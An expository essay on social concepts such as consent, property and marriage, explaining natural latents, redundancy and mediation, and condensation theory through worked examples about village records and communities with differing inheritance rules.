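# Contested, Plural and Evolving Social Concepts such as Consent, Property and Marriage

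## What are contested, plural and evolving social concepts, and what is a latent variable?

Consent, property and marriage are social concepts. People use them to classify one another's acts and circumstances (she agreed to this, that field is his, those two are husband and wife), and the classification brings rights and duties. What counts as consent, property or marriage depends on the people who use these concepts. Two people are married only if enough of the right people accept that they are, and in most places one of those people must also record the marriage. Water does not depend on people in this way. A lake was water before anyone had a word for it, and it would still have been water if everyone had been wrong about what it was made of.

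Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, explains how deep this difference goes. With a natural kind such as gold, nobody might know the conditions that make something gold, and everything anybody believes about its nature could be false. A community cannot be that ignorant or mistaken about what counts as marriage there. For a couple to marry, they, the official and the witnesses must all accept that they are marrying, and all of them rely on general rules, accepted in their community, about what makes a couple married. Individuals can still make mistakes, and outsiders can be completely wrong, because only the people whose acceptance establishes the kind are protected from wholesale error. An anthropologist from elsewhere has to find out what marriage is in that place and may get it badly wrong. An AI system that learns about marriage from human records is in much the same position.

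There are still objective facts about marriage, even though marriage exists only because people believe in it. *The Construction of Social Reality* (Searle, 1995) gives the example of a sister's wedding on December 14. The date of that wedding is as much a fact as the hydrogen atom having one electron, and someone who says it was on the 15th is mistaken.

### Conventions and institutional facts

One answer to how acceptance produces facts of this kind starts from convention. In the Ohio town where the philosopher David Lewis grew up, the telephone system used to cut off local calls without warning after three minutes. The two people could resume the call only if one rang back and the other waited. Residents fell into the habit of having the original caller ring back. Nobody decreed this, and a rule that the older person should ring would have worked nearly as well. Lewis's *Convention* (1969)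 defines a convention as a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. The situation has to be a coordination problem, meaning one in which people do well only if their choices fit together.

Herders who each graze one part of a common and keep off the rest are following a convention, but Lewis declined to call their portions property. A squatter may occupy land by the same kind of convention, even though someone else has legal title and can call the police. The economist Robert Sugden found a further difficulty, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). Suppose two people want the same thing, and each can fight for it or give way. The rule "fight if you already hold it, otherwise give way" is stable, since neither person gains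 by departing from it alone. But the one who is ready to fight would rather the other were not, so the general wish for conformity that Lewis's definition requires is missing. Property looks much more like this case than like the telephone calls, because few people care who calls back, while a change in the rules of ownership leaves somebody poorer.

Searle's own answer uses rules. An institutional fact, which exists only within a human institution, has the general form "X counts as Y in context C". *Human Social Reality and Language* applies this form to marriage in layers: certain noises count as a sentence of English, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, a certain sort of promise counts as a contract, and a certain sort of contract counts as getting married. Each new status holds only because people collectively accept it, and it brings powers and obligations that no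 physical description of the noises would include. Searle distinguished such rules from conventions. The king being the tallest piece in chess is a convention that could easily have been different, but chess could not exist without rules such as the one that checkmate wins.

The C in the formula leaves room for rival versions of a concept, because the same words spoken before the same witnesses can count as marrying in one context and as nothing in another. But the formula doesn't specify how to decide which context one is in.

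Philosophers also disagree about whether people's acceptance alone establishes a social kind such as marriage. Ruth Millikan, whose view is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology*, holds that the millions of actual marriages, each copied from earlier ones, help establish the kind. On Searle's view, they merely fall under a rule that people's attitudes have already fixed. The disagreement affects which data are most useful for learning a social concept. If Searle is right, the best evidence is whatever reveals what people accept, but if Millikan is right, a record of how couples pair off, live and part is evidence of the concept's source as well as its use.

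### Contested, plural, evolving

A concept is *contested* when people argue over its content, *plural* when communities apply different versions of it side by side, and *evolving* when its content changes over time. A concept can have some of these properties without the others, but they are easy to confuse because the best-known disputes over marriage have involved all three.

In English criminal law, people disagree about what consent requires even when they are reading the same statutory definition. Under section 74 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as quoted in *R v Lawrence* (2020), a note by the law reform charity JUSTICE, people consent if they agree "by choice" and are both free to choose and capable of choosing. In that case, which the courts spell *Lawrance*, a man falsely told a woman that he had had a vasectomy, and they had sex twice without contraception. According to the judgment,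 published as the National Archives' *Lawrance, R. v*, he wrote to her the next morning that he was still fertile, and she later found that she was pregnant and had a termination. The prosecution argued that the lie cancelled her consent, but the Court of Appeal held that a lie about fertility was not closely enough connected to the act of intercourse to do so. Krebs (2020), in *Rape, consent and a lie about fertility*, objected that the outcome in such cases can still depend on subtleties that are hard to justify. Murray and Beattie (2021), in *Conditional Consent and Sexual Offences*, went further and called the ruling a wrong turn that resulted from repeated misreadings of earlier cases.

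The concept of property has changed with much less dispute. English law traditionally sorted personal property into things in possession, such as a bicycle, and things in action, such as a debt that one can sue for. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, explained in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* that crypto-tokens fit neither category well. Under the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025), dated 2 December 2025, failing to fit either category no longer prevents a thing from being the object of personal property rights. Judges had already been moving that way, and the Law Commission presented the Act as removing the remaining uncertainty. The concept expanded without a rival community applying a different version, and without anyone having to give up their idea of ownership.

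Marriage shows plurality most clearly. Suppose a couple has a religious wedding but never registers the marriage, in a country where only civil registration has legal effect. Their congregation regards them as married, and the tax office regards them as single. The priest and the tax inspector need not be in dispute. Each may know the other's rules, and both sets of rules may have been unchanged for a century. Lawyers call the presence of several such sets of rules in one place legal pluralism.

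A single concept can be contested, plural and evolving at once. While English lawyers were arguing over section 74, France changed its law of rape. The old definition of sexual assault required violence, constraint, threat or surprise. According to a report of the French Sénat, earlier lawmakers deliberately left out the word "consent" because they feared that trials would examine the victim's "morality" instead of the conduct of the accused. A law of 6 November 2025, summarised in AP-HP's *Loi n° 2025-1057 du 6 novembre 2025* (2025), a notice from the Paris public hospitals, now defines sexual assault by the absence of consent, which must be free, informed, specific, prior and revocable. The bill text in the Sénat's *Proposition de loi modifiant la définition pénale du viol* adds that nobody may infer consent from silence alone. So consent has evolved in France and differs between France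 and England, and lawyers in both countries have argued about what it includes. French judges may well have to decide whether consent is still "informed" when it follows a lie about a vasectomy.

These conditions cause different problems for a learner. If a concept is evolving, old evidence misleads unless the learner knows when it dates from. If a concept is plural, a judgment means little unless the learner knows who made it. Contested concepts are harder to handle, because even perfect, up-to-date data from a single community may contain no settled answer to the hard cases. Some philosophers, following W. B. Gallie, think the argument over certain concepts can never end.

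### Latent variables and observables

Imagine that a stranger who has never heard of marriage receives the papers of a small village. The parish register lists names in pairs, the land deeds often carry two names, and the household lists show certain adults living together. When one person in a pair dies, the other tends to inherit. Old residents remember who sat beside whom in church. The stranger soon notices that the same pairs keep appearing across these sources. A single unseen list of who is married to whom would explain all of these matches.

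That list is a *latent variable* (or latent), a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain what people do observe. The register, the deeds, the household lists and the seating in church are the *observables*. Statisticians and scientists routinely use latents, and other people use them without the name when they attribute a friend's short replies, late nights and lost appetite to worry.

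*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) names two properties that a good latent can have. *Mediation* means that once you know the latent, learning one observable doesn't help you predict the others. If you know that Anna and Tom are married, finding both their names on a deed doesn't help you guess whether they shared a pew. *Redundancy* means that you can work out the latent from any one of the observables alone. The list of married couples is redundant in this sense if the register, the deeds and the seating plan are each enough to rebuild the whole list.

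A latent can satisfy only one of the two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate mediation with a die of unknown bias. The bias accounts for everything the rolls have in common, but a single roll reveals very little about it, so redundancy fails. They illustrate redundancy with a photograph of a bicycle, where any small patch of the frame shows its colour. The patches could also share something else, such as late-afternoon light, and then colour alone would not mediate between them. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both conditions for well-separated portions of the gas, which makes it what they call a *natural latent*. They also prove that when two observers make the same predictions about the observables, a natural latent is exactly what guarantees that one observer's concept can be translated into the other's.

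Real villages meet these conditions less neatly than a gas does. Rich couples may be more likely both to hold land jointly and to have their own pew. Wealth then links the deeds to the seating even once we know who is married, so mediation fails. If a brother and sister share a house, the household lists no longer show exactly who is married, so redundancy fails too. Small failures are not necessarily a problem, because Wentworth and Lorell's results allow for approximation. The problem is more serious if half the couples married only before the registrar and half only before a religious elder. The register and the elder's memory then give two different lists, and it is no longer obvious that there is a single list behind them.

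An official record is distinct from the thing it records. In an exchange with Searle, the philosopher Barry Smith objected to Searle's treating a blip on a bank's computer disk as money. Smith argued that the blip only represents money, and that Searle had confused the record with the thing recorded. Searle's later article, *Human Social Reality and Language*, likewise describes what the bank keeps on its disk as a representation. Similarly, a clerk who misspells a name in a marriage register or loses a page has damaged an observable, but the couple are still married.

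A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature but not part of it. Marriage is different, because on Searle's account the neighbours' treatment of Anna and Tom as a couple is both evidence that they are married and part of what makes them married. If enough of the observables change, the latent variable changes too.

### Why a learning system has to settle on a version

Wentworth and Lorell begin by asking when translation is possible between minds whose internal concepts may differ, such as humans and AIs, or humans from different cultures. An old reason for doubt, associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that two models can make exactly the same predictions while using quite different internal concepts. But there is also evidence for optimism. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done most of the work of finding candidate meanings before they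 hear the word, and researchers find what look like human concepts inside neural networks. This evidence is about concepts in general, so it doesn't establish that what holds for "dog" also holds for "married".

A system that learns from human data takes in the judgments of many communities, mostly unlabelled by community. The mixture causes problems only when the communities disagree. For example, a woman might ask such a system for help with a pension claim after the death of her husband, whom she married in a religious ceremony that the state never registered. If the system fills in the form as though she were a widow, it applies her congregation's concept of marriage, and if it tells her that she has no claim, it applies the state's. If it averages over its data and says that she is "probably" married, it gives an answer that neither community would give. The best reply may be to explain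 that her congregation considers her a widow and the state does not, and to ask what the form is for. But she must still tick a box or leave it blank, and advice about that choice has to follow somebody's rules. If the designers haven't chosen whose, the system will tend towards the version that is most common or clearest in its data, which may not be the one that most people hold or the one that governs her case.

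The first question is whether a single latent variable lies behind all the verdicts, records and habits that people attach to a word like "marriage", and whether a careful enough observer could recover it. Mathematics and measurement can help answer this. If there are several latent variables, the second question is which of them an AI should follow, and for whom. Data alone can't settle this, because communities with different versions of the concept may each have described their own practice correctly.

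## When must two observers arrive at the same latent variable?

Suppose Alice and Bob study the same village's papers separately and end up making the same predictions about them. The latent variable in Alice's model is a list of who is married to whom. Bob's model has its own latent, which may look nothing like hers. Wentworth and Lorell worked out what conditions Alice's latent must meet for her to be certain, without seeing Bob's, that the value of hers can be worked out from the value of his.

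### The conditions

Let X₁ be the parish register and X₂ the land deeds. Alice and Bob must agree on these observables, meaning they give the same probability to every possible combination of register and deeds. They may disagree about anything else, such as the seating in church. Each of their latents must also mediate between the two documents. Whether a latent mediates depends on what Alice and Bob believe, so they can meet this condition even if they share a mistake about the village.

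Wentworth and Lorell measure departures from these conditions in bits. The *entropy* of a variable, written H, measures uncertainty about its value. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has none. H(Λ | X₁) is the average entropy that remains in a latent Λ once you know X₁. A latent is redundant to within ε if H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most ε bits.

*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The error in mediation is the mutual information that remains between the register and the deeds once you know the latent variable.

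### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that if one latent mediates between the observables and another is redundant over them, the mediator determines the redundant one. The exact case has a short proof. Suppose Bob's latent mediates between the register and the deeds, and either document alone is enough to work out Alice's. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, the two documents are independent, so anything computed from one is independent of anything computed from the other. But Alice's latent can be computed from either document with the same result, so it must then be independent of itself. Something that can vary, such as a coin flip, isn't independent of itself, because knowing its value removes any uncertainty about it. Alice's latent can therefore have only one value for each value of Bob's.

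When the conditions hold only approximately, the entropy left in Alice's latent once you know Bob's is at most the mediation error of his latent plus the two redundancy errors of hers.

A natural latent, which both mediates and is redundant, is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it and so contains at least as much information. It is also the largest redundant latent, since it determines all the others. Suppose Alice's list of couples is natural over the register and the deeds. Bob's mediator might be a fuller list that also gives each household's wealth, and he could read the couples off it. The number of couples is also redundant, and anyone with Alice's list can count them. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in how they label the same information.

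Nothing weaker than a natural latent would give Alice this certainty. Bob may use any latent that mediates, including a memorised copy of the register. The register mediates between itself and the deeds because, once it is known, it can't vary and is therefore independent of them. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute*, make the same observation about any pair of variables. Bob could equally well memorise the deeds. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from the register alone and from the deeds alone, which is the redundancy condition. Her latent must also mediate, because otherwise one that never varies would give her the guarantee trivially.

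The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob has memorised the register, he has enough information to work out who is married, but he may never have listed those people and may have no word for being married. Wentworth and Lorell accept that two agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words go with which latents. Similarly, an AI system's internal variables could together determine a human concept even if no single variable corresponds to it.

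### A thousand flips, twice

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which for a coin is the side that came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once you know it. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch almost always has the same median.

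The exception is a coin that is close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the first median only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range covers about 6% of the possibilities, and the doubt there is roughly one bit, which suggests an average error of about 0.06 bits. The full calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within twice that, about 0.12 bits. One of the two redundancy errors is zero, so counting them separately tightens the bound to 0.058 bits.

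The median is still not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. If 990 of Carol's first 1,000 flips came up heads, she should expect about 990 in the next batch, which she couldn't predict from "mostly heads" alone. She could predict it from the bias, but no finite number of flips reveals the bias exactly.

How one groups the observables also matters. One can learn far more about a die's bias from 500 rolls than from one, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating 1,000 rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each. Having fewer observables also helps because their error bounds get worse as the number of observables grows. By the same reasoning, one can learn little about a village's idea of marriage from one neighbour's opinion of one couple, but might learn most of it from either of two large groups of neighbours.

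### Why exact agreement is rare

A table can show the probability of every combination of register and deeds, with a row for each possible register and a column for each possible set of deeds. An exact natural latent exists only if the nonzero cells form separate blocks that share no row or column, and if register and deeds are independent within each block. The latent is then the label of the block. If a careless clerk gives every entry in the register some small chance of being wrong, any register could accompany any deeds, so the blocks merge into one and the label no longer distinguishes anything.

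Information theorists had measured what two variables share decades before anyone spoke of natural latents. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner considered which variables Alice, seeing only X₁, and Bob, seeing only X₂, could both compute with certainty. Their *common information* is the entropy of the largest such variable, which is the entropy of the block label. Aaron Wyner's common information, from 1975, is the least information about the two observables that an exact mediator can carry. Bruno and Vaccaro explain it as the amount of shared randomness two processors need to produce a correlated pair of outputs while working separately.

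Mutual information always lies between Gács and Körner's measure of common information and Wyner's. An exact natural latent must be computable from either observable and explain everything they have in common, so it exists only when all three are equal.

| Pair of observables | Both can extract exactly (Gács–Körner) | Mutual information | Needed to explain everything (Wyner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin flip and a perfect copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
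| The same, with a fresh flip replacing the copy 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| The same, with the copy wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Two bell-curve quantities with correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.737 | 1.585 |

If one observable is a copy of the other that is wrong 1% of the time, nearly all of the mutual information remains, but there is nothing that both observers can extract with certainty. When the copy is wrong 10% of the time, the full explanation that needs the fewest bits is a hidden coin flip, with each observable a separate copy of it that is wrong about 5% of the time. That explanation takes 0.873 bits to account for 0.531 bits of correlation.

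The extra bits are information about the latent that neither observer can get alone. To see how much, it helps to use a weaker form of redundancy, in which X₁ doesn't have to settle the latent but only has to reveal as much about it as X₁ and X₂ would together. The error is whatever X₂ adds once you know X₁, and there is a matching error the other way round. For any latent and any two observables, these errors obey a sum rule:

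*the two redundancy errors together = the information the latent carries about both observables − the mutual information between the observables + the mediation error.*

The rule holds because the information two variables together give about a third equals the information one of them gives plus whatever the other then adds. For the copy that is wrong 10% of the time, a latent with no mediation error must carry at least 0.873 bits. Its redundancy errors therefore total at least 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits, or at least 0.171 bits each if they are equal.

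Computing Wyner's quantity for a larger table may be impractical. Bruno and Vaccaro prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no fast method can solve every case unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. They connect it to finding large rectangles of nonzero cells in the table, a problem already known to be hard. Even approximating the answer closely is hard in the worst case, though particular tables may be easy.

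### The half-bit floor

Mathematicians can calculate the whole trade-off when the observables are jointly Gaussian (roughly, when they follow a shared bell curve). *Introduction*, a 2026 post that opens a series on this case, reports that in any such system, a latent that meets the redundancy conditions exactly carries no information unless the observables coincide perfectly in some respect.

Suppose Alice and Bob require a latent that explains all the correlation between their observations. If that correlation is 0.8, the larger of their two redundancy errors is at least 0.42 bits. This minimum rises toward half a bit as the correlation approaches 1. It drops to zero only when the observations are identical, because either one can then serve as the latent.

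The same apparent paradox arises with an ordinary die. Alice and Bob each have a long run of rolls of the same die, and the bias explains everything their runs have in common. If Alice adds Bob's rolls to hers, she doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate of the bias. She gains about half a bit of information this way, however many rolls she had to begin with, even if her estimate was already extremely good.

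At a correlation of 0.8, observers can cut the redundancy error from 0.42 to 0.26 bits by leaving 0.05 of the 0.737 bits of mutual information unexplained. The smallest they can make the larger of the mediation and redundancy errors is 0.16 bits, or about 0.21 when the correlation is very close to 1. These minimums are also lower bounds under Wentworth and Lorell's stricter condition, because H(Λ | X₁) is never smaller than the weaker redundancy error used here.

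We shouldn't expect the same numbers for marriage. *Introduction* includes the caveat that the world is not even approximately Gaussian, and verdicts such as "married" and "single" don't follow a bell curve. But the sum rule holds for every distribution, so two observers with noisy evidence about marriage should expect some remainder in any concept that fully explains what their evidence has in common. They would have to measure how big it is.

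The same series predicts that when two observers track many features at once, the best shared latent keeps the features on which their observations are strongly correlated and drops the weakly correlated ones entirely. As their observations become less correlated, the concept loses whole components one by one instead of gradually blurring. Nobody has shown that marriage behaves this way, but if it did, two observers with less and less evidence in common might stop sharing anything about inheritance while still agreeing about who lives with whom.

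### From a graded latent to a sharp one

A latent that satisfies mediation and the weaker form of redundancy is a *stochastic* natural latent. If it satisfies the stricter form, with H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) close to zero, it is a *deterministic* natural latent. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) introduced the stricter definition, which is useful because two deterministic latents over the same observables must contain approximately the same information, whereas a stochastic latent can carry extra noise unrelated to the observables.

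A reader suggested the example of a bathroom's temperature when Wentworth and Lorell were working on the relation between the two definitions. The temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, then once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about how warm the room is by checking your skin. So temperature is roughly a stochastic natural latent, even though you can't work out the exact temperature from either observation. The deterministic latent is the coarser fact of whether the room is above or below the point at which the mirror fogs.

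Social concepts often seem to have both stochastic and deterministic latents behind them. A couple can be more or less committed to each other, but they are usually either married or not. If a stochastic natural latent always comes with a deterministic one, then wherever a graded quantity satisfies the conditions for a natural latent well enough, a sharp category satisfies them nearly as well.

When there are no errors, this is easy to prove because the block label is itself a deterministic natural latent. The approximate case was much harder. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"). Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen spent about 20 hours working through it before they found a fatal flaw in one step, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural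 Latent* (2026). Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair the proof, but their theorems about translation were unaffected because those use the deterministic definition.

Harwood and Gillen still thought the claim was true. In numerical searches over small tables, the errors of the best deterministic latent were never more than about 1.82 times those of the best stochastic one. They could almost prove the claim for two yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to be yes or no, but had no promising approach to a general proof. The question was still open in July 2026.

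Lorell (2026) settled the conjecture in *Redux*, published on 11 August 2026, with a proof that he produced with AI models over about a month and verified with the proof checker Lean. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many possible values, there is a deterministic latent whose three errors (one for mediation, two for redundancy) add up to at most 1,771 times the corresponding total for any stochastic latent. A reader who had independently formalised the conjecture confirmed that the proof also covers that version. Readers then reduced the multiplier to 698 and then 96, extended the result to any number of observables, and proved that the multiplier can't be lower than 1.948.

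The size of the multiplier matters in practice because whether a couple is married is a yes-or-no fact, which holds at most one bit. If a stochastic latent's errors total 0.01 bits, a multiplier of 96 guarantees only that there is a deterministic latent whose errors total at most 0.96 bits, which is almost no guarantee. A multiplier of 2 would lower that limit to 0.02 bits and make the theorem useful. Numerical evidence suggests that the true multiplier is close to 2, but nobody has proved it.

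Requiring a deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one can increase the redundancy error by more than any fixed multiple. A counterexample by the AI model Claude Opus 5, which a reader posted under Lorell's proof, uses a coin flip and a noisy copy of it. The stochastic latent occasionally reveals the original flip and is otherwise blank, so it explains a small part of the correlation and has a correspondingly small redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't reveal the flip only occasionally. It must either explain nothing, and so mediate slightly less well than the stochastic latent, or have a redundancy error many times larger. Allowing it to mediate slightly less well removes the problem.

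### What Alice and Bob must already agree on

Alice and Bob must assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables; close agreement isn't enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a communication channel that takes in a million random bits. Suppose Alice is nearly certain that the output is a perfect copy, and Bob is nearly certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them, which is very little next to a million. For Alice, the million-bit message is almost exactly a natural latent. Bob sees almost no correlation between input and output to explain, so for him a latent that never varies is almost exactly natural, and the two latents differ by a million bits.

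Some readers of the post replied that Alice and Bob don't nearly agree in any ordinary sense, and that someone weighing two rival theories would keep a separate set of concepts for each. That does seem to be how people think, and it suggests that bits of evidence are a poor measure of how far apart two observers are. But the counterexample still shows that if an AI system predicted people's verdicts about marriage almost as well as people do, the theorem would not guarantee that it had their concept. The post partly fixes this with a standard way of constructing latents, so that observers with similar predictions get similar latents, but the guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows.

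Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe, because the division determines which latent they find. If they divide the village's papers by source, with the register on one side and the deeds on the other, both sides contain the list of couples. If they instead divide the papers by household, with the east side of the village in one pile and the west side in another, the list is no longer redundant, because knowing who is married on the east side reveals almost nothing about who is married on the west side. The two piles still share the village's custom, for instance that couples hold land jointly and widows inherit, which is much closer to the community's version of marriage than a list of couples is.

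Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents have settled on a division, and their theorem gives no reason to prefer one division to another. Alice and Bob could also put the congregation's papers in one pile and the state's in the other, but what the piles have in common might then be too little for either community to recognise as marriage.

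## What is there to recover when communities hold different versions?

A small invented example, simple enough to work through by hand, shows exactly what an observer can recover when two communities follow partly different rules. Real communities are much messier.

### Two communities and three rules

Communities A and B farm neighbouring valleys. They share a rule, C, about whether a surviving spouse inherits the couple's land. Each community also has its own rule, a in A and b in B, about whether the surviving spouse inherits the couple's animals. An observer who has just arrived assumes that each of the three rules is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others, so there are three bits to learn.

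The observer interviews four elders. A1 and A2, from community A, each correctly report C and a. B1 and B2, from community B, each correctly report C and b.

If the observer listens only to A1 and A2, the natural latent is the pair (C, a). The observer can work it out from either elder's report, and it accounts for everything the two reports have in common. It is community A's version of marriage, as far as inheritance goes. In the same way, (C, b) is the natural latent over B1 and B2.

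No natural latent exists over all four elders. The largest latent that is redundant over all of them is C. The documentation of dit, a software package for information theory, describes a game that shows why. Each player sees one variable, and without communicating, they must all write down the same symbol, which should vary as much as possible. A1 can't write anything that depends on a, because the elders of B don't know it, and B1 can't use b for the same reason. That leaves C, the land rule, which carries one bit of information.

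The smallest mediator is (C, a, b), which contains three bits. A1 and A2 always give identical reports, and identical reports can't be independent while their content is uncertain. A mediator must therefore determine what A1 and A2 report, which requires determining C and a. B1 and B2 also always agree, so it must determine C and b for the same reason.

A better observer couldn't close the gap between one bit and three, because nobody in the example makes a mistake. If the observer uses C alone, two bits of agreement remain unexplained, because the elders of A also agree on a and the elders of B also agree on b. If the observer uses (C, a, b), each elder's report leaves one of the three bits undetermined.

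A weaker kind of redundancy gives an answer. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) describes a *weak* natural latent, which must be possible to work out from the remaining observables when any one is left out, rather than from each alone. Any three of the four elders include at least one from each community, so (C, a, b) qualifies. On this definition, a single latent lies behind everyone's testimony, but no elder knows all of it.

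### How the division of the evidence decides the answer

Wentworth and Lorell allow observers to group observables before looking for a latent. There are seven ways to divide four elders into two groups, and each division has an exact natural latent.

| Division of the elders | Natural latent | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 against B1 and B2 | C | 1 |
| One elder from each community against the other two (two ways) | (C, a, b) | 3 |
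| One elder of A against the other three (two ways) | (C, a) | 2 |
| One elder of B against the other three (two ways) | (C, b) | 2 |

Dividing the elders by community gives a small shared core. It contains only what can be said about marriage in all of these valleys, and nothing about the animals.

If each group contains an elder from each community, both groups know all three rules. The latent is then an indexed concept, meaning one whose content depends on the community. For example, the surviving spouse might inherit the animals in A but not in B. Two large random samples of human writing resemble this division more than the first, provided the observer can tell which community each passage describes.

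The result is less obvious when the elders are divided one against three. A1 knows C and a. The other three elders know C, a and b, but b does not help predict A1's report. So the latent is A's version of marriage, even though two of the three elders in the larger group come from B.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist, and use words for those latents. Following that suggestion here leaves four candidates for the word "marriage". All four are exact, so the observer can't choose between them by looking for the smallest error.

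The shared core is this clean only because a and b are independent. Neighbours usually influence each other. Suppose B's rule about animals matches A's 90% of the time, like the noisy copy with a 10% error rate in *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026). Adding the bit for C, communities A and B have 1.531 bits of mutual information, but explaining it completely takes 1.873 bits, and each can work out only the one bit of C with certainty. The core is one bit when a and b are independent and two bits when they always match, but no exact natural latent exists at any stage in between.

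### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* allows many latents instead of requiring one for the whole collection of observables. It attaches each latent to the subset of observables it helps to explain.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an information desk. The clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook that has any of those tags. The only thing to minimize is the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. A notebook on differential equations might be tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, because otherwise the same material would appear in two notebooks, and the clerk would have to fetch both copies for a visitor who asked about both subjects.

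In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latents and the questions are observables. Each observable must be exactly recoverable from the latents that carry its tag. For any set of observables, the *conditioned score* adds up the entropies of all the latents that carry at least one of their tags, counting only the entropy left in each latent once you know the latents *above* it, those with all of its tags and more. The clerk always fetches those as well, so a notebook needn't repeat what they contain.

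The score is always at least the joint entropy of the observables in question, because the clerk must fetch enough to answer. A condensation is *perfect* if its score equals the joint entropy for every set of observables.

In a perfect condensation for the four elders, C has all four tags, a has A1 and A2, and b has B1 and B2. The table below compares the number of bits it requires with the number required by three other arrangements of the same information.

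| Arrangement | Asked about A1 | A1 and A2 | A1 and B1 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C for everyone, a for A, b for B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| One notebook (C, a, b) for everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (C, a) for A and (C, b) for B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A separate report for each elder | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Smallest possible cost | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If everyone shares a single notebook, a visitor who asks only about A1 also has to read B's rule. If each community has its own notebook, the rule about land appears in both, and a visitor who asks about both communities reads it twice. Unlike these two arrangements, the first one lets a visitor read as little as possible for all fifteen sets of questions they might ask.

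Each latent we found by dividing the elders consists of one or more of these three. The shared core is C, A's version is C with a, and the indexed concept is all three. An observer with the condensation doesn't have to decide in advance which latent to call marriage.

Condensation still depends on what the observer starts with. Eisenstat wrote of *given variables* rather than "observable" ones because, as Demski explains, dividing experience into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme on it. Demski prefers to think of them as questions that interest us. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), he adds that two agents need only agree that these variables exist, and can disagree about their values. Even so, if the observer had interviewed only one elder of B, b would have a single tag. Condensation also gives a single tag to an individual's quirks, so the custom of a whole community would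 look like one person's eccentricity.

### What two good condensations must agree on

Theorem 5.15 of Eisenstat's paper, as Gillen and Chiang present it, relates any two perfect condensations of the same observables. Each latent in one, together with everything above it, determines the corresponding combination in the other, and vice versa.

Nothing lies above C, so any two observers with perfect condensations of the elders' reports must both have C, up to a change of labels. They must also agree on (C, a) and on (C, b), but they needn't agree on a by itself. Suppose one observer records whether a surviving spouse in A inherits the animals, and the other records whether A treats animals the same way as land. Either one-bit record, combined with C, is enough to rebuild the elders' reports. But you can't infer anything about one record from the other unless you also know C.

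So the structure is unique, in that two careful observers will find the same shared rule and the same complete version for each community. Its lower parts can still be worded in different ways. The elders' reports can't settle whether A's rule about animals is a rule in its own right or an exception to a rule about land, because that is a matter of description. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, calls the agreement "cumulative" for this reason.

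A perfect condensation requires each observable, on its own, to determine all the latents that carry its tag. The elders in the example do this because they know their own rules perfectly, but no real group of respondents would. Theorem 6.8 covers the imperfect case, in which some of the information in one observer's latent may be in neighbouring latents in the other's model. The second observer may then use a somewhat larger set of latents to recover the first observer's latent. The theorem bounds the remaining uncertainty by how far the second observer's latents depart from the expected pattern of independence, and by how hard it is to recover the first observer's latent from the observables.

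*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) discusses when such a bound is useful, giving definitions and an informal account of what should follow from them. If both observers have nearly perfect condensations whose latents are *well separated*, meaning roughly that no two latents have nearly the same tags, their latents should correspond one to one. A rule that 100 households follow and another that 98 of the same households follow would probably not be well separated. Without good separation, the most one can expect is that a few of the other observer's latents together determine each latent.

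One of Eisenstat's examples, a random walk, is a good model of communities whose customs change gradually from one to the next. Villages along a road might each differ from the last by one small step in a random direction. Suppose two observers divide the road into districts at different points and describe each district by the customs at its boundary. Their districts don't match, but neither observer is wrong. Someone who knows the customs of a few of the first observer's boundary villages can still make a good guess about the customs of any of the second's.

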